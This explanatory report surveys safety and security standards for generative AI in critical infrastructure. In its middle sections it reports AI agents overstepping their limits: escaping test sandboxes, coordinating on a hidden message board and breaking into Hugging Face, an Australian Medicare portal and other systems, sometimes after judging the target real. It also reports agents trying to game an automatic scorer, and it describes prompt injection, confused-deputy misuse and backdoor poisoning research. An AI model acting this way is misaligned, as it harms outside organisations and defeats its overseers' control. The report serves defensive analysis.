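# Safety and security standards for generative AI in critical systems

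## Critical systems, safety, security and standards

Generative AI is software that produces text, computer code, images or plans in response to a request. Most of it is built on large language models (LLMs), which learn patterns from very large collections of text and use them to compose replies. An agent is a generative model connected to tools, such as a mailbox, a database or a control panel, so it can act as well as write. Power companies, hospitals, airlines, banks and public offices have started to use both.

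An LLM can state a falsehood as fluently as a fact, and it may treat text from an untrusted source as an instruction. Its output is also usually partly random, so the same question can produce different answers. Engineers have traditionally approved pumps, brakes and signals by specifying what the device must do and then showing that it does so. Generative AI is poorly suited to that procedure. Before an organisation uses it for critical work, someone therefore has to decide which protections it needs, how to check them, and who has the power to enforce them.

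### Where generative AI enters a critical system

A critical system is one whose failure can injure people, damage property or the environment, or stop an essential service. Whether a system is critical depends on the consequences of failure, not on who owns it. An infusion pump on a hospital ward and the network that settles payments between banks are both critical, but the canteen booking system at a nuclear power station is not. Many critical systems contain operational technology (OT), which is hardware and software that monitors or controls physical equipment and processes, such as pumps, turbines and railway signals. Others, like the payment network, consist entirely of ordinary computing, and their failure causes loss of money or service.

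The Purdue model, a common way to map OT, arranges the networks of an industrial site in layers. Sensors and valves sit at level 0, the small computers that drive them at level 1, supervision of a process or a whole site at levels 2 and 3, and business networks at levels 4 and 5. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six allied countries, uses these layers to sort AI applications. LLMs typically work at levels 4 and 5, sometimes on data exported from the plant, while the models at levels 0 to 3 are mostly predictive ones that learn from sensor readings. Choosing protections requires distinguishing only three places where generative AI can enter.

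The first case is office work around the system. A model summarises maintenance records, drafts a purchase order or answers questions from staff, and its output reaches machines only through people. This is the least risky case, but an office assistant may read network diagrams, asset inventories and logic diagrams, which CISA and its partners class as highly valuable to attackers.

The next use is advising control-room operators. The model recommends, for example, when to take a generator out of service or which alarm to look at first, and the operator decides. The operator's judgement is often the only thing that prevents a bad recommendation from affecting the physical process.

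In direct control, the model's output itself changes a setting, opens a valve or rewrites a controller's program. Some modern controllers already run small predictive models for tasks such as load balancing and spotting anomalies, though these are not generative. CISA and its partners advise owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. Two of their reasons are that an AI system may not respond within the strict time limits of a physical process and that a problem can escalate before operators notice it.

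The boundaries between these places are not always firm. If an operator accepts every recommendation, the AI is in effect in control. Owners may also acquire AI through equipment they buy, since some OT devices now have it built in and may need an internet connection to work. The same guidance therefore tells owners to demand details of AI features from their suppliers and to keep the ability to switch those features off.

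### Safety and security

Safety is freedom from unacceptable harm, whether intentional or not, to people, property or the environment. Security is the protection of information and systems against people who try to read, change or disrupt them. Usage varies, which causes confusion. CISA and its partners use "safety" only for physical safety, which engineers call functional safety, and they describe security as preserving confidentiality, integrity and availability. AI companies often use "safety" more broadly, to include whether a model will help a user build a weapon.

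Safety and security usually support each other, but they can conflict, as in the design of a door with an electric lock. The door must unlock in a fire so that people can get out, but otherwise stay locked against intruders. The designer has to decide what the lock does when the power fails. If it opens, the occupants can escape, but a thief can get in by cutting the power. If it stays locked, the thief remains outside, but the occupants may be trapped in a fire. Builders often avoid this problem with a bar that opens the door only from the inside. Some also connect the lock to the fire alarm, in which case anyone who can set off the alarm can open the door. Such doors fall within the scope of this report because the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes fire control systems and physical access control in its definition of operational technology (OT).

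Generative AI raises both safety and security problems. An LLM can hallucinate, producing a plausible but false answer without any attacker involved. This reliability failure becomes a safety problem when somebody acts on the answer. An LLM is also open to prompt injection, an attack in which someone places text where the model will read it, written to make the model follow that person's instructions. Both result in fluent but wrong output, and the person who receives it may be unable to tell which has occurred. Measures against one can leave the other unaddressed. Keeping intruders out of a mailbox does not prevent hallucination, and a good score on ordinary questions is weak evidence of how a model will behave when somebody is trying to mislead it.

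Later sections return to the following invented example. A water utility adds chlorine to drinking water. Too little lets dangerous microbes survive, and too much can make the water harmful. The utility has given an LLM-based agent access to its maintenance mailbox, which receives messages from outside contractors, and to the logs of its chlorine and flow sensors. The agent uses this information to work out whether the dose should change, and sends the operator on duty a proposal with a short reason. If the operator approves, the new value goes to the controller that runs the dosing pump.

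At present, the agent gives advice. It would have direct control if the utility dropped the approval step, and it would be doing office work if it only wrote the monthly maintenance summary. The agent might propose a sharp increase in the dose because a contractor wrote that a sensor was reading low because of dirt, and it misread the message as a report of low chlorine. It might also do so because an outsider sent an email designed to produce that proposal. The operator would see the same figure on the screen in either case. The natural security response would be to disconnect the agent at the first suspicion of an attack, but, as with the fire door, that would create a hazard if staff had come to depend on the agent for dosing.

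### From a control to a law

A control here means a technical or organisational measure that lowers a stated risk and that somebody can check, not the operation of equipment such as a pump. At the utility, one control might be a rule in the dosing controller that rejects any value outside a fixed range. Another might be a requirement that two people approve a large change. "Staff should be careful with AI" is not a control, because it doesn't specify a risk and nobody could check whether the utility had complied.

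A standard is a document in which a recognised body sets out requirements or guidance for repeated use, so that utilities and buyers do not each have to invent their own controls and questions. One body can adopt another's standard. For example, the European committee CEN approved ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this field, as a European standard without modification.

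Conformity assessment is any procedure that checks whether something meets a standard. Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission, applies the term to a product, a process, a system, a person or a body. It matters which of these was assessed, because a certificate for a company's management procedures is no evidence that its AI agent doses chlorine correctly. The assessor's independence matters too. The result is called a declaration if the maker vouches for its own product and a certification if an outside body does. According to a note in the international vocabulary, which Gaia-X's *Attestation* reproduces, a statement of conformity does not in itself provide any legal guarantee.

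A standard has no legal force of its own. A legislature or regulator can make it compulsory, or can accept compliance with it as evidence of compliance with the law, as the EU does with its harmonised standards. A buyer can also bind a supplier to a standard by contract.

Several kinds of organisation work along this chain:

| Who | What they do |
|---|---|
| ISO and IEC | Publish international standards, IEC for electrical and electronic technology and ISO for most other fields; they write many computing and AI standards jointly. |
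| ETSI | Writes European standards for telecommunications and digital technology, including baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. |
| CEN-CENELEC | Two European committees that adopt international standards for Europe and write others, some at the European Commission's request. |
| NIST | Publishes guidelines and catalogues of controls for the US government, which many private organisations also use, and helps industry to write voluntary standards. |
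| Cybersecurity agencies | Warn of threats and advise on defences; examples are CISA and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. |
| Sector regulators | License and inspect operators or products in one field, such as aviation, medical devices or drinking water, and can penalise them. |
| AI security institutes | Test AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses, largely by agreement with the developers. |
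| Auditors | Check a product or organisation against a standard; accreditation bodies check the auditors. |

In practice the roles overlap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* lists the tasks under a presidential order of June 2026. One task was for the Treasury, the National Security Agency, CISA, NIST and others to develop a single voluntary framework under which AI companies would disclose their models.

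CISA and its partners observed in December 2025 that international technical standards for AI were broadly designed for ordinary IT and that standards for OT were lacking. They referred owners to three ETSI documents on securing AI and told them to judge how far current standards applied to their plant. An auditor can check the invented utility's passwords against a mature standard, but would have much less guidance for judging whether an LLM is fit to propose a chlorine dose.

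### Why US documents now refer to "Super Intelligence"

US documents on this subject use two sets of terms. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which is printed in full in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. As far as the law permits, federal agencies must write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory papers. They need not alter earlier regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents. A week before signing the order, Trump had argued at the United Nations that "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

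For now, only the name has changed. The order defines "Super Intelligence" (SI) as US statute already defines "artificial intelligence", roughly as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set. A simple program that predicts when a pump will fail therefore counts as SI. Researchers commonly use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, and a reader who assumes that meaning in a federal document will misunderstand it.

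*What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, notes that the order changes no statute and places no duty on private parties. The order did give the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose a new legal definition, which only Congress could enact. In late November, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, would soon make the term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details.

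Two changes of name matter most here:

| Earlier name | Name since autumn 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, then Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | The centre at NIST that evaluates AI models and works with their developers |
| Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems (COSAiS) | Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems (COSIS) | A NIST project that adapts its general catalogue of security controls to AI |

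NIST (2025) reported in June 2025 that the Commerce Secretary planned to turn the AI Safety Institute into CAISI, which has since been renamed CAISSI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, leads unclassified evaluations of risks such as cyberattack and chemical weapons, and helps to develop voluntary standards. Its listed tasks do not include licensing AI agents for use in waterworks.

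NIST's control project was renamed *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* on 20 October, but the agency left earlier publications unchanged, so the outline available for download still has "AI Systems" in its title. CAISI and CAISSI are likewise the same body, and the name on a paper depends on its date. Below, "AI" is the general term, and "SI" appears only in names and titles.

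### The main views

People who accept all these definitions still disagree about what to require. Some hold that generative AI should stay out of safety decisions. Others would extend the cybersecurity standards that organisations already follow, arguing that an AI system is software and needs access rules, logs and audits like any other. Others expect attackers to deceive the model eventually, and want designs that limit the damage a deceived model can do. There is also a case for safety certification by each sector's regulators, who know the consequences of a failure in an aircraft or a hospital. Whatever the approach, people also disagree about whether to rely on binding law or on voluntary standards and commitments, such as the accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on the day of the renaming order.

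One body may hold several of these views. In a single document, CISA and its partners advise that LLMs almost certainly should not make safety decisions in operational technology, ask owners to bring AI into their existing security frameworks, and call for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual operation. They also state that the guidance is all voluntary.

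## How generative AI adds vulnerabilities to a system

A vulnerability is a weakness that an attacker can exploit or that can cause damage by accident. Critical systems had many vulnerabilities before anyone connected an LLM to them, so a weakness in a system that uses an LLM is not necessarily due to the model. One test is whether the weakness would remain if the system's owner replaced the model with an ordinary program or a clerk. If it would, engineers probably already know the right control, and the remaining question is why nobody applied it. If it would not, the owner may need a control that no existing standard describes.

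If the agent were removed from the hypothetical water utility, a cleverly worded email could no longer change the chlorine dose, but an intruder with the controller's password still could. Many other weaknesses exist without the model, but adding it makes them easier to exploit or harder to notice.

### Instructions and data in one stream of text

Ordinary software keeps commands separate from data. If a customer of the utility registers under the name "Delete all records", a well-written billing program stores those words as a name, because the programmer fixed the database command in advance and left a slot in it for the name. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Mostafavi, 2026), a survey of 206 works, describes this separation as a basic rule of traditional software and also mentions processor features that block stored data from running as code.

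An LLM has no such slot. The owner's standing instructions, the user's request and every document the model reads reach it as one sequence of text. Developers do label the parts, but the labels are themselves text that the model has learned to take into account, and nothing outside the model enforces them. Mostafavi writes an agent's next action as a draw from a probability distribution:

*aₜ ~ P(aₜ | Hₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁; θ)*

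Here *aₜ* is the action at step *t*, *Hₜ₋₁* is the history of the run so far, *oₜ₋₁* is the latest thing the agent has read, such as an email, and *θ* is the model's learned parameters. The action's probability is conditioned on the email as well as the owner's instructions, so the email can change the odds of any action, including one the owner never wanted. Because the action is drawn at random, the same email might have no effect in one run and succeed in another.

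This makes prompt injection possible. The attacker may be the user, or someone who never touches the system but leaves text where the agent will find it, which is called indirect prompt injection. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with CISA and four others, gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware. Mostafavi equates any untrusted text that an agent retrieves with executable code. That comparison is too strong, because a processor runs every valid instruction, whereas a model often ignores planted text. How often it does so has to be measured, and an owner who relies on it is depending on a probability rather than a fixed rule like the billing program's.

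In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a large number of agents that it meant to keep apart, but they found a place to leave one another messages. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an agent that recognised in its written reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI concluded that its agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents, and that this left them open to manipulation. No outsider planted the message, so this was not prompt injection in the usual sense, but in both cases text from a source with no authority can work as an instruction.

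If the utility replaced its agent with a web form that had fields for a sensor number, a date and a reading, a contractor could still enter a false reading. But the contractor could not use prompt injection to make the form propose a dose, because there would be no model to follow the injected instructions.

### The confused deputy

An agent usually works with its own permissions, which may be wider than those of the person using it. A contractor who cannot open the utility's staff records may be able to get them by asking an agent that can. Security engineers call a program in this position a confused deputy, because it uses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority.

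The Australian guidance gives a hypothetical example in which a company gives an agent broad write access to the file system so that it can install software updates. An insider without administrator rights asks the agent to apply a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent has permission to delete the logs, so it does both without any leaked password or software malfunction. In a similar scenario about a procurement agent, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that the audit trail lists a trusted agent, so the record looks normal and investigators lose time.

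A confused deputy can misuse its authority in response to an open request as well as hidden text, and it can be conventional software rather than an LLM. In the July tests, the deputy was an internal store of software packages that had internet access. OpenAI's agents had no direct access and lacked the authority to connect, but they got the store to make connections for them.

By the removal test, this weakness is old, and so is the remedy, which is to check at every step whether the person asking is entitled to the action. An LLM makes the remedy harder to apply because an agent accepts any request that can be put into words, whereas a conventional program accepts a short list of requests and its programmer can attach a check to each. Owners also tend to grant agents broad access because they cannot list in advance what the agents will need. The Australian guidance mentions calendar assistants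 that can read everyone's meetings, and systems that check permissions only at startup and keep relying on the result after it is out of date.

### Tampered training data, model files and tools

A generative AI model depends on material from many sources, and an attacker can tamper with any of it. The developer trains the model on text from the public web, the organization using it may download it from a sharing site, and the model may call tools that other companies run.

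Data poisoning is tampering with training data. The attacker usually wants a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger phrase. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed share of the training text, say 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. They also trained versions of the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, each written to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger. They ran each of the 24 combinations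 three times, producing 72 models.

The attack counted as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, which is higher for less probable text, by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, while 100 documents did not work. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text for the 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest model. The largest model was not protected by being trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

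The number of poisoned documents also mattered far more than their share of the training data when the team resumed training an existing model to make it switch from English to German after a trigger. The same was true in fine-tuning, a shorter stage of training that shapes how a finished model responds. There, the backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse.

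The experiment by Souly and colleagues undermines the idea that a model is safe from poisoning because it is large, but it does not show that 250 web pages could make a model propose the wrong chlorine dose. They chose gibberish as the output because it was easy to measure during training, and a model that produces gibberish is a nuisance that its users will notice. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. Their largest model was also small compared with leading commercial ones, and an attacker would still have to get the documents into a developer's training data. However, an owner would find such a backdoor hard to detect, because ordinary tests do not contain the trigger.

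Attacks on model files are more familiar. In May 2026, somebody published a repository under OpenAI's name on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, and it delivered malware to people who used it. Hugging Face removed the repository after the security company HiddenLayer reported it, according to CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026). The repository fetched the malware from elsewhere only when a user ran it, so a scan of the stored files would not have found the malware. Daily Security Review's *Fake OpenAI Repo Trended on Hugging Face Before Malware Found* suggests that platforms verify who may publish under a well-known name. The same check would help with ordinary software, such as a fake accounting program, which could trick users in the same way.

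Any program can call a compromised service, but an LLM connected to tools has two further vulnerabilities. It chooses tools by their descriptions and, according to the Australian guidance, chooses those with persuasive descriptions more often. The tool's reply then becomes part of the model's input, where it can act as an injected instruction.

Removing the model therefore eliminates backdoors learned from text, but not the problem of untrustworthy suppliers. Even these backdoors have a precedent in older machine learning, since an attacker can also mislead a spam filter through the messages it learns from.

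### Flaws in code that a model writes

Utilities and hospitals may depend on code written by an LLM even if they never use one to control pumps or treat patients. Models learn to program from existing code, some of which is insecure, and developers often judge generated code by whether it passes tests. These tests mostly check that the intended features work, and less often check that the program rejects requests it should refuse. For example, if an engineer at a water utility asks for a script that lets contractors upload sensor readings, the script may do this correctly but also accept files from anyone who finds its address.

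In its lessons from the July incident, OpenAI lists common ways security gaps enter a system: human error, unrelated changes that combine over days or weeks, and changes by someone who lacks the security context. The last also describes a model that writes a single function without knowing where that function will run.

OpenAI also came across a case during training in which an agent had to recreate a software library without access to the original, but found a way to reach the original and copied it. The agent received a high score, and the training then reinforced the behaviour. The copied code was not necessarily insecure, but the automatic check had confirmed only that the output matched. An owner who accepts AI-written code because it passed such checks knows just as little about how it passed them.

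Generative AI can also add a vulnerability by inventing the name of a software package in the code it writes. Programs routinely install packages from public registries, so if an attacker registers the invented name, anyone who then runs the code installs the attacker's package. A human author can create the same vulnerability by mistyping a name or relying on an outdated manual.

Exploitable code counts as an old weakness under the removal test, because people wrote it long before LLMs existed. It has known controls, such as code review and security testing, but a model can produce code faster than people can review it. Removing the model also helps less here than elsewhere, because the code it wrote stays in service.

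### Actions that nobody asked for

Most of the weaknesses above cause harm only if an attacker exploits them or a colleague is careless. In 2026, however, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed cases in which agents broke into other organisations' computers although nobody had told them to attack those targets.

#### Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a test in which agents try to exploit flaws in practice software. It had switched off some of its products' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of their isolated environment and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, they ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process datasets for the site, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. They also gained administrator-level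 access to a cluster of machines.

Two staff members of METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI to find out what had driven the agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents were on the unauthorised message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI stresses that the agents were looking for solutions online, while METR's team thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Both attribute much of the activity to tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

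METR's inquiry was independent, but OpenAI could remove non-public information from the text. METR says that nothing important to its conclusions is missing, except where it notes this. There was also so much material that the team had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable.

Ordinary controls were missing. Many test environments shared one credential, the internal package store gave indirect access to the internet, and research systems had little monitoring. People also had chances to intervene. An alert on 27 June led responders to the agents' activity, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of the package store. They took it offline and rebuilt it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026)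 describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, and OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

#### The Australian Medicare portal

An internal OpenAI agent tasked with researching medical spending turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, after failing to get non-public data from another Australian health body. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister confirmed the agent gained unauthorised access to files there. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes OpenAI's later email to the government, which said the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

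Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal was a legacy system and that the responsible minister asked for its data to be moved to a better-protected platform. Keeping exposed systems up to date and watching them for intruders are basic controls, and both seem to have failed. OpenAI also had no effective limit on what the agent could do when a website refused it. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, OpenAI's chief strategy officer told a parliamentary hearing that the breach was "not super-sophisticated" and agreed that it might have gone undiscovered without the company's email. By the time of the hearing, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

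#### Anthropic's evaluations

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they could access the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that supplied the test environment.

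In the most serious case, a model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In another, a model found a fictional setup guide that listed a nonexistent software package. It published a malicious package under that name, which was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. Anthropic says that checking every internet connection before the tests and watching the logs during them would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

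Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models' training. This seems mostly fair, since the models had false information about where they were. But in all four runs of the most serious case, the model's reasoning eventually identified the target as real, and the model continued the attack. A newer model stopped when it reached the same conclusion.

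#### How long discovery took

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 16 July, through its own detection | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI |
| Medicare portal | 19 June, Australian time | By 12 August | Email of 10 September, read on 11 September | 24 September |
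| Anthropic's evaluations | From April | 24 July | From 27 July; one organisation still not reached on 30 July | 30 July |

Only Hugging Face detected its intruder without outside help. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face contained the attack and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. At Medicare, OpenAI's email came 83 days after the break-in. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

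Customers were not using any of these agents as products, and all the agents ran without some of the usual safeguards. OpenAI reports from preliminary experiments that its production set-up can cut the tendency to attack outside systems to less than 1% of the level in testing, but no independent party has confirmed that figure. The incidents therefore show that such actions are possible, but they do not show how common they would be at a utility. The Medicare case is the most relevant for ordinary owners because the task had nothing to do with hacking.

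The removal test has to cover both the victim's system and the agent operator's. The Medicare portal contained no LLM, and a human intruder could have used the same flaw, so generative AI did not create that weakness. For the operator, the danger is new in one respect, because the agents took steps that nobody wrote. A computer worm also spreads beyond its author's control, but it follows its author's instructions.

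### Falsehoods that people and programs act on

An LLM generates a probable continuation of the text before it, which can be false. The utility's agent might report that a technician cleaned a sensor in March when no record shows this, and the operator might then cancel an inspection. The danger grows when other software uses the output. The Australian guidance warns that one agent can pass a hallucination to the next, which treats it as fact.

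Something similar happened on the message board in July, although the false statement was a mistaken inference rather than an invention. Agents inferred from the published description of ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained an answer, but OpenAI's own version did not. They repeated the claim to one another, and many kept working against Hugging Face days after they had found the correct answer. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their scores.

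In Anthropic's malicious package case, the model first reasoned correctly that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack. It then wrongly concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. It acted on that conclusion and never revisited it.

Even without the model, the utility would have to cope with faulty sensors and mistaken colleagues. But a sensor usually fails in ways an engineer can describe in advance, such as sticking at one value, drifting or going silent, and an alarm can detect each of these. A false sentence from an LLM has no such warning sign, and it may come with a convincing reason.

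### The six weaknesses compared

| Weakness | Source | What it threatens | Equivalent in older software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The model reads instructions and data as one stream of text | Any advice or action the model produces | Partial: text typed into a form can hijack a badly written database query, but programmers can prevent this by separating commands from data |
| Confused deputy | The agent acts with its own authority for people who have less | Restricted records, payments and settings, and the value of audit logs | Yes, wherever a program acts for others without checking their rights |
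| Tampering with data, model files or tools | The model depends on material from many outside parties | The model's behaviour and the computers that run it | Yes for files and tools; for training data, only in older machine learning |
| Flaws in AI-written code | The model learns from imperfect code, and tests rarely cover security | Any system that runs the code, even after the model has gone | Yes, in code that people write |
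| Unauthorised actions | The agent pursues its task by means that nobody approved | The owner's systems and those of outsiders | Partial: worms also spread out of control, but they follow steps that someone wrote |
| Falsehoods | The model produces probable text, which may be untrue | Decisions by operators and by connected programs | Partial: sensors and databases can also be wrong, but their faults are easier to specify and detect |

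## The case for keeping generative AI out of safety decisions

A safety decision is one that can injure somebody if it is wrong, such as whether to keep a boiler running while its pressure rises. Engineers already automate many of these decisions with devices whose failures they understand. They can estimate how often a pressure switch sticks, for example, and fit a second one, but nobody can yet do the same for an LLM.

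Those who want to keep generative AI out of safety decisions conclude that anyone who wants to install a model must first show that it is safe, and that the older device should stay in use until then. Unpredictable failures and serious harm are enough for them to reach this conclusion, even if models perform well on average.

### Official advice on plants and agents

In their December 2025 guidance on operational technology, nine agencies, including CISA, say that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because AI can hallucinate and may be too unreliable to make critical decisions independently. The agencies do not object to automation in general. Their definition of AI includes the simple if-then programs in industrial controllers and some safety instrumented systems, which shut a process down when it leaves its limits.

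The agencies give examples of AI use for each level of the Purdue model:

| Purdue level | What is there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Supplying data to train models, mostly predictive ones |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small predictive models that spot anomalies, balance loads or help to maintain a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervision of one process | Predictive models that warn operators of early signs of equipment trouble |
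| 3 | Supervision of a whole site | Predicting maintenance needs; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | LLMs and agents that improve workflows; analysis of plant and office data to detect threats |

Predictive models may therefore work close to a safety function. They take a fixed set of readings and return a number or a category, which makes them easier to test than a model that accepts any text. The agent at the hypothetical water utility does not fit this scheme well, because it reads email on the business network and proposes a setting for a controller at level 1.

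The agencies would not let such an agent log in to the control network. They prefer that the plant send data out, ideally over a one-way link, so that the AI system never has lasting access to that network. The utility would send the agent copies of the sensor readings, and the operator would enter any approved dose by hand. Somebody who took over the agent could still mislead the operator, but could not use the agent's connection to reach the pump.

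Owners should also decide in advance how poor the AI's output must be before the process returns to conventional automation or manual operation. Their emergency procedures should include steps for bypassing or replacing the AI. Manual operation is a fallback only if staff still know how to do it, and the agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skill. They suggest training operators to check the AI's output against other instruments or their own senses.

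An owner should first ask whether an established technology would do the job. The guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days ahead, with targets of 25% less downtime and 15% lower maintenance costs. The only risk it lists is that the owner might replace equipment too early, which would cost money but hurt nobody. A missed failure could be more serious, so the project may be a less suitable first use of AI than the assessment makes it look.

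In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and five partners, all of which had also signed the December guidance, set a broader limit for agents. They said organisations should use agents only for "low-risk and non-sensitive tasks" and never give them broad access to critical systems. This would exclude an agent that approves large payments, even though it makes no physical safety decisions. Yet the same document recommends human approval before high-impact actions such as system resets, which would be unnecessary if agents did only low-risk work. It also recommends increasing an agent's independence in stages. The restriction is best read as an initial limit that owners may relax as they gain experience.

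### Cummings's argument about weapons

In *Prohibiting Generative AI in any Form of Weapon Control* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues that governments and other organisations should ban generative AI from controlling, directing or guiding any weapon until researchers can model and predict hallucinations. The US Office of Naval Research partly funded the work.

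Cummings's first premise is that generative models hallucinate and nobody can predict when. She cites hallucination rates of 28.6% for GPT-4 in scientific writing and 58% in legal analysis. A system supplied with relevant documents still hallucinated in 27.6% of cases when summarising news. These figures describe old models, but her premise depends less on how often errors occur than on whether anyone can predict them. She also says that neural networks produce a different output every time they run, which is an overstatement. CISA and its partners note that engineers usually build the randomness into LLMs. Without it, a model would repeat its mistakes when given the same input, which would help investigators, but an owner still would not know in advance which inputs cause them.

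She then argues that using weapons requires judgement that these models lack. An autopilot can keep a drone level, and stored rules can keep it inside a set area, but some situations fit no rule. In 1991 the United States bombed an Iraqi plant with a sign in English identifying it as a baby milk factory. US officials called the sign a ruse and said the plant made biological weapons, and people still dispute who was right. According to Cummings, LLMs can imitate the reasoning needed in such a case but cannot do it dependably. She cites, among other evidence, a study in which GPT-4 succeeded at about 12% of planning attempts without substantial human help. Of her premises, this one has weakened the most over time, because the models' abilities have improved more than anything else she criticises.

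Her practical evidence comes from self-driving cars. Their neural networks are mostly not generative, but US crash reports show that they also perceive things that are not there. Failing to detect an object accounts for about 10% of the crashes, and braking for a nonexistent object accounts for twice as many. The industry did not know how common these errors were until the cars were on real roads, and companies still employ remote staff to help the cars. The comparison is useful but imperfect, because vision systems and LLMs fail in different ways. State agencies have also let the cars operate despite the risk, which shows that regulators sometimes accept unpredictable AI in a dangerous role.

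She thinks human supervision would not solve the problem. Operators who receive a lot of false information under time pressure become overloaded and are then prone to automation bias, following a machine's recommendation without question. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, similarly objects that debates about human oversight of military AI distract from the technology's inaccuracy.

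The last premise is that generative AI is immature. Military drones had 30 years of development before their first deployment in 1995, while generative AI reached the market after about six years of commercial work and no military testing. Years of development are a crude measure of maturity, but Cummings argues that engineers learn how a system fails through long testing.

### Does the argument apply to civil systems?

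Cummings would ban generative AI from every safety-critical system, including those that could injure people only indirectly, and she puts medical transcription by LLMs in her high-risk group. Her position is much stricter than the advice from CISA and its partners, who expect that utilities will use LLMs in their offices.

Others accept her reasoning but not the ban. Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Assured Autonomy*, agree that her point "extends beyond weapons" to any setting where people cannot model, bound and monitor rare failures. The New Lines Institute (2026) likewise states in a policy report that complex machine-learning models come with no performance guarantees. But Dai and colleagues propose surrounding the model with hard constraints, monitoring and a fallback. The model then only makes proposals, and a separate process decides what to do with them.

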